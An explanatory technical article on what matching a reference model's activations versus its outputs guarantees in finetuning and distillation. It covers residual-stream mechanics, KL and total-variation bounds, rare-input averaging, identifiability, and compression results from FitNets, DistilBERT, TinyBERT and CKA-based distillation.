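# Matching activations or outputs in finetuning: what each guarantees about a model's behaviour

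## Two ways to copy a model: its activations or its outputs

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Finetuning adjusts the weights of an already trained network through further training. Developers often use it to make one model copy another. A small model may copy a large one because the small one costs less to run, or a model may copy its own behaviour under a different prompt. The model that supplies the target is the reference model, and its weights usually stay frozen. The model whose weights change is the trained model. Researchers in model compression, where most of these methods began, call the two models the teacher and the student.

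Output matching trains a model on the text that a reference model writes or the probabilities it assigns to each next token. Activation matching trains the model to bring its activations closer to the reference model's. Activations, also called hidden states, are the vectors of numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. The matching error is the distance that remains between the two models' activations after training, and it always applies to particular inputs, layers and positions in the text.

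### From one token to the next

One example is Qwen2.5-7B, a model whose weights Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2024. It has 28 layers, according to the team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The configuration file for its chat version on the model-hosting site Hugging Face gives a vector width of 3,584 numbers and a vocabulary size of 152,064.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector of 3,584 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Layers pass information to one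 another only through this stream.

Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head at position $t$ computes a weight $A_{t,s}$ for its own position and every earlier position $s$, and adds to the stream

$$W_O\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_V\,h_s ,$$

where $h_s$ is the vector at position $s$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The second addition comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks take as input a rescaled copy of the stream and leave the stream itself at its own scale.

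After layer 28, a final normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The unembedding, a matrix with 152,064 rows and 3,584 columns, turns the result into logits, one score $z_v$ for each vocabulary entry $v$. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, $p(v)=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. A program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process runs again for the new position.

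Attention in each layer uses the vectors that earlier positions had when they entered that layer, so changing a layer 10 activation in the prompt can alter a word hundreds of tokens later. Layer 28 is the last layer, so no attention reads the vector that comes out of it. That vector affects the next-token probabilities at its own position and influences later positions only through the token sampled from those probabilities.

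### The two training objectives

Write $h^{\theta}_{\ell,t}(x)$ for the trained model's activation after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ of text $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, and $h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}(x)$ for the reference model's. Activation matching lowers the summed squared distance

$$L_{\text{act}}(\theta)=\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h^{\theta}_{\ell,t}(x)-h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}(x)\right\rVert^{2}$$

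over a chosen set of texts, layers and positions. Dividing by the number of terms gives the mean squared error that most papers report.

Output matching compares probability distributions over the vocabulary. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta)=\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}p^{\text{ref}}_{t}(v)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{ref}}_{t}(v)}{p^{\theta}_{t}(v)} ,$$

which is zero exactly when the two models give the same probabilities at every position in the sum. Many papers use cross-entropy instead, $-\sum_v p^{\text{ref}}_t(v)\log p^{\theta}_t(v)$. It exceeds the KL divergence by the entropy of the reference distribution, a quantity that the trained model's weights cannot change, so both measures push the weights in the same direction. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.5, 0.3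 and 0.2. With natural logarithms the cross-entropy is 0.887, the entropy 0.802 and the KL divergence 0.085. Training can remove only the last of these.

The developer often has only text from the reference model. The loss at each position is then $-\log p^{\theta}_t(y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the token that the reference model generated. Averaged over many samples from the same context, this loss approaches the cross-entropy, but a training set normally has only one or a few samples for each context.

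For both objectives, the developer must choose what text each model reads and which positions to sum over. The two models can read different text. For example, the reference model may have an extra instruction before the request, in which case the developer must also decide which of its positions correspond to which of the trained model's. The sum can cover every position, only the prompt or only the answer.

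Matching activations also requires choosing which layers to match and how to measure the distance between activations. Kovalev and Tikhomirov (2025), in *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models*, tried matching all layers, the last layer, the last trainable layer and combinations of these on a single Qwen model. Cosine similarity, one possible distance measure, compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths, and it requires the vectors to have equal width. Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, avoid this requirement by measuring how strongly the two models' hidden states vary together across a batch.

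For output matching, the equivalent choices are the direction of the KL divergence and the temperature. The formula above penalises the trained model for giving low probability to anything the reference model might write. Swapping the two distributions instead penalises it for writing what the reference model almost never would. The temperature divides both models' logits before the softmax, and a value above one flattens the distributions and gives unlikely tokens more influence on the loss.

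Finally, the developer decides which weights may change. A common choice is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original matrix and trains only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 114,688 trainable numbers, compared with 12.8 million in the matrix itself. With either objective, this limit can leave a matching error that further training cannot remove.

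### How much each target contains

Activations look like much the richer signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, matching the residual stream after every layer gives 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 target numbers for each token. A sampled token is one choice among 152,064 entries, which carries at most $\log_2 152{,}064$, or about 17.2 bits, and it would carry that much only if every entry were equally likely. In ordinary text the next token is often easy to guess, so the usual figure is far lower. (The tokenizer has slightly fewer entries than the matrix has rows. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), on the preceding generation of models, puts a similar surplus down to the needs of distributed training. The difference does not affect the rounded figure.)

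Numbers and bits are different units, and the raw count overstates how much information the activations contain. Each layer's vector is the previous layer's vector plus an addition, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. Even after a large correction for this overlap, the activations still contain much more information than the outputs.

Full logits carry less information than the activations but much more than a single sampled token. There are more logits than activations, 152,064 to 100,352, but the model computes all the logits from one vector using its unembedding matrix, so anyone who has that matrix needs only 3,584 numbers to determine them. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) shows what a single token leaves out, using BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Given "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful"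 and a blank, BERT puts high probability on "day" and "life", followed by a long tail of sensible candidates such as "future", "story" and "world". A student that sees only the word "day" has to learn about the other candidates from other sentences.

A developer can get sampled text just by querying the reference model, but full logits require a service that returns them, and activations require the weights or help from someone who has them. Activation matching is simplest when both models have the same shape, because each vector then has an obvious counterpart.

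### Hints, DistilBERT and TinyBERT

Activation matching began as a way to train deep, narrow student networks. By 2014 researchers could compress an image classifier by training a smaller network on its output probabilities, a method known as knowledge distillation. This worked badly when the student was much deeper than the teacher, because very deep and narrow networks were hard to train. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) therefore gave the student a "hint", the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers. It first trained the lower part of the student to predict the hint, minimising the squared distance between prediction and hint, with an extra learned map to bridge the difference in width. It then trained the whole student on the teacher's softened probabilities and the true labels.

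On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a student with about 30,000 parameters misclassified 1.9% of the test images after training on labels alone. Adding the teacher's probabilities cut the error to 0.65%, and adding the hint as well cut it to 0.51%. The teacher, with about 361,000 parameters, misclassified 0.55%. Romero and colleagues attribute the hint's gain to optimisation, since the last two students differ only in where in weight space the output training starts. The hint gives the student a good starting point, and training on outputs then determines what it does.

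DistilBERT applied the idea to language models. Sanh and colleagues halved the number of layers in BERT, initialized the student from every second layer of the teacher, and trained it on three losses: cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, BERT's ordinary loss on masked words, and a cosine loss that aligned the directions of the hidden states. The student kept 97% of BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with 40% fewer parameters. Removing the loss on the teacher's probabilities lowered the GLUE score by 2.96 points and removing the cosine loss lowered it by 1.46, so matching hidden states helped, but less than matching outputs. The cosine loss may also have covered very little of the network, since *LEAF* (2025), a paper on compressing text-embedding models, notes that the published code appears to apply it only to the last layer.

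*TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) matched far more of the teacher's internal activations. The student had four layers of width 312, and the teacher had twelve of width 768. The student's layers learned to match every third teacher layer, with a learned matrix $W_h$ to convert between widths. The loss on hidden states was the mean squared error between $H^{S}W_h$ and $H^{T}$, and further terms matched the embeddings and the attention scores. The first stage of training used general text and did not match the teacher's outputs, because preliminary experiments had shown no benefit from adding them. The second stage used each task's data and repeated the internal matching before matching the outputs.

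Jiao and colleagues' ablations suggest that matching the teacher's internal states and matching its outputs helped the student in different ways. The full method averaged 75.6 on four development sets. The average fell to 72.9 without the hidden-state term, 71.0 without the attention term, and 73.5 with plain labels in place of the teacher's logits. It fell to 56.3 without any matching inside the transformer layers, but they attribute this to the first stage, where those layers then received no training signal and so began the second stage poorly initialized. The average also dropped, to 71.3, when the student copied the teacher's bottom four layers instead of evenly spaced ones.

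All of these students also received output training, and they were graded on how many test items they got right. That is a sensible way to test compression, but it only weakly tests whether the student copies its teacher. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the best FitNets student made about 51 mistakes and its teacher made about 55. They must have disagreed on at least a few digits, and those disagreements count in the student's favour. A developer who wants a copy to refuse the same requests as the original, or to resist the same misleading hints, needs it to agree with the original, including on inputs outside the training set.

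The architecture gives reasons to doubt that similar activations and similar behaviour go together. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models can therefore give identical outputs while their activations lie far apart. They also found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, whereas squared distance weights errors in all dimensions equally. If two models share the final normalisation and the unembedding, and their last-layer vectors are exactly equal, their logits are equal too. Training doesn't reach exact equality, though, and mathematics can only partly establish how far a small remaining error can move the outputs. Experiments are needed to show whether the model with the smaller matching error behaves more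 like its reference on the inputs that matter to its developer.

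## What a small activation error implies about outputs

Suppose first that training succeeds completely and the matching error at the last layer is zero. Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector after the last layer at one position, $N$ the final normalisation, and $w_i$ the row of the unembedding for token $i$. The logit of token $i$ is

$$z_i=w_i\cdot N(h).$$

Two models that share $N$ and the unembedding, and have the same $h$ at a position, therefore give the same next-token probabilities there. This covers only one position in one text. Two models generate text with the same probabilities only if their last vectors give equal probabilities at every position of every text that either could produce.

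Matching the final activations guarantees matching outputs only if the student and the reference model share an unembedding. A student with its own unembedding can reproduce the reference model's final activations perfectly and still assign different probabilities. A developer who finetunes a copy of the reference model can rule this out by freezing the final normalisation and the unembedding.

### Zero error at a middle layer

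Now suppose the developer matches layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. Because of attention, the stream at position $t$ after layer 11 depends on the layer 10 vectors at positions 1 to $t$. If two models have equal vectors at all of those positions and the same weights in layer 11, their vectors after layer 11 are also equal at those positions. The same step applies to each layer from 12 to 28, and the last-layer result then applies.

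This proof requires matching activations on the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's. Otherwise, the prompt's activations can differ between the models, and attention carries the difference into the answer.

If the later layers differ, equal activations at layer 10 imply nothing about the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies a network simple enough to solve exactly, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, whose hidden vector is $W_1x$. It shows that networks with the same hidden vectors can compute different functions, because changing $W_2$ alone can change the function. For instance, replacing $W_2$ with $-W_2$ reverses the sign of every output but leaves every hidden vector unchanged.

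In finetuning, whether the later layers stay identical to the reference's depends on the rest of the training set-up. A loss on layer 10's activations alone sends no gradient to layers 11 to 28. If the trained model started as an exact copy of the reference, those layers keep the reference's weights unless a second loss term or weight decay changes them. The argument doesn't apply to a student with a different architecture, because it never had the reference's later layers.

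### From the length of an error to a change in probability

Training always leaves some error. Write $e$ for the difference between the trained model's last vector and the reference's, and ignore the normalisation for the moment. The gap between the logits of tokens $i$ and $j$ then changes by

$$\left|(w_i-w_j)\cdot e\right|\le\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert .$$

The left side is the actual change, which depends on the direction of the error. The right side is an upper limit that depends only on the error's length, which activation matching reduces.

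A model with two coordinates and two possible answers, "yes" and "no", shows how much activation error and output error can differ. Let $w_{\text{yes}}-w_{\text{no}}=(0,20)$, so the logit gap is 20 times the second coordinate, regardless of the first. The reference vector $(10,\,0.1)$ gives a gap of 2 and a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$ for "yes".

| Model | Last vector | Squared error | Logit gap | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence from reference |
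|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (10, 0.1) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Copy A | (9, 0.1) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Copy B | (10, −0.1) | 0.04 | −2 | 0.12 | 1.52 |

Copy B has one twenty-fifth of copy A's squared error and gives the opposite answer. Copy A's outputs are exactly the reference's.

By the inequality, the reference's top token $i$ stays ahead of token $j$ as long as $\lVert e\rVert$ is smaller than a safe distance of $(z_i-z_j)/\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert$. Here that distance is 2/20 = 0.1, or a squared error of 0.01. A developer with both models' weights could compute this distance for every other token at a given position and take the smallest. Where the reference's top two logits are nearly equal, the safe distance is close to zero.

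A similar limit applies to the whole distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that the KL divergence is at most half the squared distance between the two models' logit vectors, after shifting each vector to have mean zero. If $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the unembedding, shifted in the same way, can stretch a vector, then

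$$\text{KL}\le\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\lVert e\rVert^2 .$$

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a bound of this type to justify penalizing activation differences. Under its stated conditions, a lower squared error gives a lower upper bound on the KL divergence. But the bound can fall while the divergence itself rises. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 200, so the bound falls from 100 for copy A to 4 for copy B, while the actual divergence rises from 0 to 1.52. A distilled model's matching loss can therefore fall while the model still writes unusable text.

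Adding the normalisation back changes the example only a little. If the unembedding is rescaled to keep the reference's gap at 2, copy A's gap becomes 2.22 and its probability of "yes" becomes 0.90, because the normalisation divides by the length of copy A's vector, which is shorter than the reference's. Copy B's vector is as long as the reference's, so its results stay the same. With normalisation, some errors also have almost no effect on the probabilities. Doubling the last vector gives a squared error equal to the original vector's squared length, but the probabilities change only because of a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero.

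For an error at a middle layer, the gradient of the logit gap with respect to that layer's activation replaces $w_i-w_j$, and the formula is only approximate and holds only for small errors. A strict limit would have to multiply the largest factors by which each later layer can stretch a difference. If each of the 18 layers after layer 10 could stretch it by a factor of 1.2, the limit would be about 27 times the original error. Such limits are usually too loose to use, so researchers measure the effect of an error directly.

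### Measured effects of equal-sized errors

The two-coordinate example shows only what is possible. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) proves the general result that displacements of equal length can change a linear readout by different amounts, but notes that the proof is not evidence about any particular model.

Real unembeddings have directions that hardly affect the logits. In GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with vectors of width 768, the unembedding's singular values measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that these values drop sharply to almost zero near the 755th, so an error along one of the last dozen or so directions barely changes the logits directly. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) defines a broader "dark space" as the 5% of directions with the smallest singular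 values, which would be about 179 directions in a model as wide as Qwen2.5-7B.

Errors in these directions can still matter. They lengthen the vector, so the final normalisation shrinks every logit and makes the model less certain. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that removing the signal along some of these directions shifted the output's entropy much more than a random baseline did. At middle layers, attention also depends on the dark directions. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) found that they help create attention sinks, tokens (often the first in the text) that receive a large share of attention. A pretrained model could lose large parts of the unembedding's spectrum and still predict text well, as long as the dark signals behind the sinks remained.

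Other experiments add an error of chosen length to a model's activations and measure how much the output changes. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, did this at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2, at every position in about 2 million tokens of web text. They compared errors in uniformly random directions with errors along the difference between two synthetic activations that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. At the same length, errors along these differences changed the next-token probabilities more. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found a similar pattern in GPT-2's gradients. From layer 3 on, the loss changes faster along differences between real activations than along random directions.

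An error left by finetuning comes from the network's own computation, so it probably lies more along the directions in which real activations vary than random noise does. If so, tests with random noise understate the harm it does. Lee and Heimersheim correct a related mistake in earlier work, which had found that errors from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, did far more damage than random errors of equal length. They used a more realistic baseline and found that the damage was generally close to what one would expect, although it varied by layer.

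Small activation errors often have little effect on a model's outputs. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer of six models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, while keeping the activations' length fixed. The rotations had little effect downstream until they passed a certain angle. Rotations in the most responsive directions changed the output about 70 times as much as those in the least responsive directions, measured by KL divergence. They also built directions for concepts such as gender from pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". Rotating towards an even mixture of two concepts took a larger angle to produce a given effect than a simple sum of squares would predict. An error concentrated on one concept can therefore have a larger effect than an error of the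 same length spread over several.

An activation's length seems to matter less than its direction at middle layers too. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites experiments by Vardhan and Sai Teja in which changing a hidden state's direction affected behaviour far more than a comparable change in its length.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) provides the best evidence that squared error is a useful guide to outputs. When its autoencoders differed only in size, with the number of active dictionary entries fixed, squared error and output KL followed a clean power law. This relationship did not hold when the number of active entries changed at test time, and a new type of autoencoder improved the outputs by more than expected from its squared error. Lower error usually means closer outputs within one method, but comparing errors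 across methods is much less reliable.

Training on outputs corrects some of the output error that remains after training on the squared error of activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on the KL divergence of the model's outputs. At the same number of active entries, these raised the model's prediction loss by less than 45% as much as autoencoders trained on squared error. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss by adding a KL term for only the last 25 million training tokens. Both studies replaced a single layer's activations in an otherwise frozen model. Finetuning can spread errors over many layers, so these percentages may not apply to it.

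### Rare inputs in an average

Papers usually report the matching error as an average over prompts. Suppose a copy has no error on 99,999 prompts and a squared error of 100 on one more. Its average squared error is 0.001, but its squared error on that one prompt is 2,500 times copy B's, which was large enough to reverse the answer. Such an error could occur with a behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger.

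By Markov's inequality, if the average squared error is $m$, at most a fraction $m/c$ of prompts can have a squared error of $c$ or more. This is the strongest guarantee the average alone can give. With the safe limit of 0.01 from the example, an average of 0.001 allows up to 10% of prompts to be over the limit. To guarantee that fewer than one prompt in 100,000 is over it, the average has to be below 0.0000001.

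Reporting the largest error helps only if the test set contains the rare prompt. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing a type of prompt that occurs once in 100,000. If all 10,000 give acceptable results, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03% for prompts drawn in the same way.

Averaging over positions and coordinates also hides errors. In a vector of 3,584 coordinates, copy B's squared error of 0.04 adds about 0.00001 to the mean squared error per coordinate. If the error occurs at only one token in a text of 1,000, it adds about 0.00000001. A single token can decide whether an answer is a refusal, but the average weights all tokens equally.

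How much a given error matters also depends on the scale of the activations. At the layer that Lee and Heimersheim studied, two real activations were on average 81.59 apart. A squared error of 1 is small by that standard, but it would be large in a model whose activations are closer together.

### Small differences over a long answer

A small difference has many chances to appear in a long answer. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. It equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to the same event.

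Suppose that, after every possible beginning of a text, the two models' next-token distributions are at most $\delta$ apart in total variation. It is possible to draw the two models' next tokens jointly, with each token still following its own model's distribution, so that they agree with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as all tokens so far agree, both models have the same context and the step repeats. After $n$ tokens the two texts are still identical with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. The total variation distance between the distributions of whole texts is therefore at most

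$$1-(1-\delta)^n .$$

For $\delta=0.001$ and 1,000 tokens, this limit is 0.63. Some pairs of models reach it, so no lower limit holds in general. For example, if the reference never writes a certain token and the copy writes it with probability 0.001 at every step, 63% of the copy's 1,000-token texts contain that token. Keeping the distance between whole texts below 0.01 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.00001.

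Total variation counts every difference in wording, so a distance of 0.63 could come entirely from harmless synonyms. But the figure also depends on the very strong assumption that the difference is small after every possible beginning. In practice, once the copy has chosen a token the reference would not have chosen, it continues from a text the reference might never have written. If training didn't cover such texts, nothing ensures that the error stays small.

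### What matching outputs guarantees

Output matching usually reduces the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality turns that directly into a limit on total variation:

$$\text{TV}\le\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}.$$

The earlier distributions, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), have a KL divergence of 0.085, so by the inequality the distance between them can be at most 0.206. The actual distance is 0.2. The limit can be calculated from the KL divergence alone, without using weights, directions or layers. In the two-coordinate example, copy B's activation error looked small, but its KL divergence of 1.52 would have shown that something was wrong.

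KL divergence is also easier to add up over a long text. The divergence between whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, averaged over beginnings that the reference model writes. If the average per token on such texts is 0.00001, the sum over 1,000 tokens is 0.01, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between whole texts to about 0.07. This requires only an average over the reference model's own texts, whereas the calculation with $\delta$ required a limit after every possible beginning. If the developer measures the divergence on text from another source, the limit applies at those positions but not to what the models generate.

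The KL divergence can't be calculated from the loss on sampled text alone, because that loss also includes the reference's unknown entropy. If the developer also has the reference's probabilities for its own sampled tokens, they can average $\log p^{\text{ref}}(y)-\log p^{\theta}(y)$ over those tokens, which removes the entropy and gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence.

All of this applies only to the prompts in the average. A large error on a rare prompt can have little effect on either the average KL divergence or the average activation error, and neither method guarantees anything on prompts of a kind that training never covered. Braun, Grant and Saxe's linear network shows why. If some input directions never occur in the training data, part of $W_1$ acts only on those directions, and changing it leaves every hidden vector and output on the training data unchanged. A new input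 that includes those directions can then receive almost any output. Braun, Grant and Saxe prove that in such networks the hidden vectors on the training data give no information about the error on a second dataset. Trained language models often generalise in similar ways, but this needs to be tested on new inputs even when the training error of either kind is low.

### Equal outputs with different activations

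A large activation error doesn't imply different outputs either. The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe changes the activations but not the outputs. An extreme case is to reverse the sign of the embedding matrix, of every matrix that takes the residual stream as input, including the unembedding, and of every matrix that adds to it. Each residual vector $h$ becomes $-h$, so its squared distance from the original is four times the squared length of $h$ and the cosine similarity is −1, but the outputs don't change.

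Rotations do not change the outputs because root-mean-square normalisation divides by a length that rotation preserves. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to prepare language models for 4-bit arithmetic, after moving the normalisation's learned factors into neighbouring matrices. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated model's outputs equal the original's on every input, so no comparison of outputs could detect the rotation. A model finetuned from its reference starts with the same coordinates and is unlikely to become fully rotated during training. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share coordinates.

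Identifiability is the study of which properties of a model follow from its output distribution. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main result for the final normalised vectors. Suppose two models give equal probabilities on all inputs, and their final vectors and unembedding vectors each vary in every direction of the space. Then one model's final vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, and its unembedding vectors are transformed to compensate.

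If two models share a frozen unembedding and give the same output probabilities, every logit difference $(w_i-w_j)\cdot N(h)$ is also the same. When the vectors $w_i-w_j$ span the space, these differences determine $N(h)$, so the models' normalised last vectors must be equal. This result doesn't extend to earlier layers, where Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem.

A 2025 paper proves that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation brings their final vectors close. In one construction, lengthening the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' final vectors, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship, never rose above 0.001. This can happen because KL divergence gives almost no weight to tokens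 with tiny probabilities, although their logits depend on the final vector as much as any others do.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) bound the logit distance by the KL divergence, but only if every token has at least some minimum probability $\tau$. The squared logit distance is then at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With 152,064 vocabulary entries, $\tau$ can be at most 1/152,064, so the factor is at least about 87 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.00001, the bound would allow a squared logit distance of about 870.

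Their experiments with image classifiers included a dataset of synthetic bird images in 33 classes, each also labelled with one of 33 attributes such as crest colour. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities classified the birds at least as well as the teacher did, but a linear classifier applied to their final vectors recovered the attributes only slightly better than chance. Students trained to match the teacher's logits were somewhat worse at naming the class, but the better logit-trained group came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on the attributes. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of matching logits from that of matching probabilities, because on this dataset the logit-trained students also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it.

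Braun, Taylor and colleagues found a similar separation inside a language model. They compared two autoencoders at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2. The one trained on activations raised the model's prediction loss by 0.145, and the one trained on outputs raised it by 0.144. The output-trained autoencoder produced much larger activation errors at every later layer, so the model reached similar predictions through different internal computations. When the researchers also trained on the later layers' activations, the errors at the last layers fell almost to the first autoencoder's level, and the prediction loss rose by only 0.125.

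Braun, Grant and Saxe changed a trained digit classifier's hidden activations so that they formed a picture of two elephants when plotted, without changing any predicted class on the training set. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights have less freedom to change their activations while keeping the same outputs. In the linear networks from the same study, the solutions least sensitive to random changes in the weights all have the same hidden vectors up to rotation and reflection. Braun, Grant and Saxe suggest that pressure towards such solutions, for example from training methods that favour small weights, may be one reason separately trained networks often develop similar representations.

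## Training a smaller model on a larger model's hidden states

Researchers have compared activation and output matching most directly in model compression. They train one student on the teacher's outputs alone and an identical student with an extra loss on the teacher's hidden states, then evaluate both on the same test. The student is often narrower than its teacher, because halving a layer's width removes about three quarters of its weights. Squared distance is undefined between vectors of different lengths, such as 640 and 1,024, so the developer needs another way to compare the two models' hidden states.

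### Comparing vectors of different widths

One solution is a learned projection, like the matrix in TinyBERT. Let $H_S$ be a table with one row for each of $N$ token positions, containing the student's hidden state of width $d_S$ at that position. Let $H_T$ be the same table for the teacher, with width $d_T$. Training adjusts a $d_S\times d_T$ matrix $W$ along with the student's weights to reduce

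$$\lVert H_SW-H_T\rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of squared differences over all entries. The developer discards $W$ when training ends.

A low value means that a linear map can recover the teacher's states from the student's. The student's vectors can still be very different from the teacher's, because multiplying all of them by an invertible matrix leaves $H_SW$ unchanged if $W$ absorbs the inverse. A student narrower than the teacher usually can't reach zero error, because the rows of $H_SW$ lie in a space of at most $d_S$ dimensions. For example, a student of width 640 can reproduce at most 640 of a teacher's 1,024 dimensions.

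Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no projection. It measures whether the positions with similar hidden states in one model also have similar hidden states in the other. After subtracting each column's mean from both tables,

$$\text{CKA}(H_S,H_T)=\frac{\lVert H_T^{\top}H_S\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_T^{\top}H_T\rVert_F\,\lVert H_S^{\top}H_S\rVert_F} .$$

CKA's numerator equals $\sum_{i,j}(s_i\cdot s_j)(t_i\cdot t_j)$, where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the student's and teacher's centred states at position $i$. For $N$ positions, each model's inner products form an $N\times N$ table of similarities, whatever the model's width. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables and ranges from 0 to 1. Dasgupta and Cohn train on the loss $1-\sqrt{\text{CKA}}$. One batch contains too few positions for a stable estimate, so they add up the matrix products from several batches before computing the ratio.

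CKA does not change if all of a model's hidden states are rotated, reflected, multiplied by a constant or shifted by a fixed vector. A student can therefore have a perfect CKA with its teacher and still produce the wrong outputs. Suppose a student has the same width and unembedding as its teacher, but its final hidden states are the teacher's with every sign reversed. CKA is 1 and the CKA loss is 0, but the student's logits also have the opposite sign, so the teacher's least likely token is the student's most likely. Training on the CKA loss alone would not correct this, so the student also needs a loss on its outputs.

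Both methods give most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose the teacher's centred states at four positions are (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a student with a single coordinate has the states 1, −1, 0 and 0. The student has the same state at the third and fourth positions, so it must give the same output at both. CKA is still 0.99995, and the best projection leaves a squared error of only 2 out of 202. Yet the teacher's answer may depend on the second coordinate, which the student has lost, as in the earlier example where a small error reversed a "yes".

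### Hidden-state losses alongside an output loss

Dasgupta and Cohn tested both methods on encoder–decoder models, which read the input with one stack of layers and write the output with another. The teachers were BART, which they used to summarise news, its multilingual version mBART, and Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. All students except the controls learned from next-token prediction, the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and a hidden-state loss that paired their layers with evenly spaced teacher layers. The controls had no hidden-state loss. The table gives the smallest and largest student for each teacher. ROUGE-2 and BLEU measure the overlap between the model's text and a human reference.

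| Task | Student size | Compression | No hidden-state loss | Projection | CKA | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, news summaries (ROUGE-2 on XSum) | 80M | 5.5× | 13.5 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| | 239M | 1.8× | 20.3 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| mBART, English to Romanian (BLEU) | 122M | 5.0× | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 27.0 |
| | 300M | 2.0× | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| Flan-T5, English to Spanish (BLEU) | 145M | 19.7× | 25.3 | did not converge | 27.2 | 28.0 |
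| | 780M | 3.6× | 30.6 | did not converge | 31.8 | 28.0 |

CKA improved on the control at every size. The projection helped slightly at compression ratios up to about three and made results worse beyond that. The larger Flan-T5 students beat their teacher because they had trained on English–Spanish sentence pairs and the teacher had not.

CKA's largest gain, 9.9 BLEU points for the smallest mBART student, also depended on a first stage of distillation on general multilingual text. Without that stage, the same student scored 8.9 BLEU with CKA. Two of the four Flan-T5 students trained with CKA converged only when they started from the weights of deeper students that had already converged.

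The paper attributes the projection's failures to hidden states that are too dissimilar for a linear map to match. Adding the losses without weights may also have contributed. The CKA loss can never exceed 1, but a squared error grows with the scale of the activations and could have outweighed the output losses. A smaller weight on the projection loss might have narrowed the gap.

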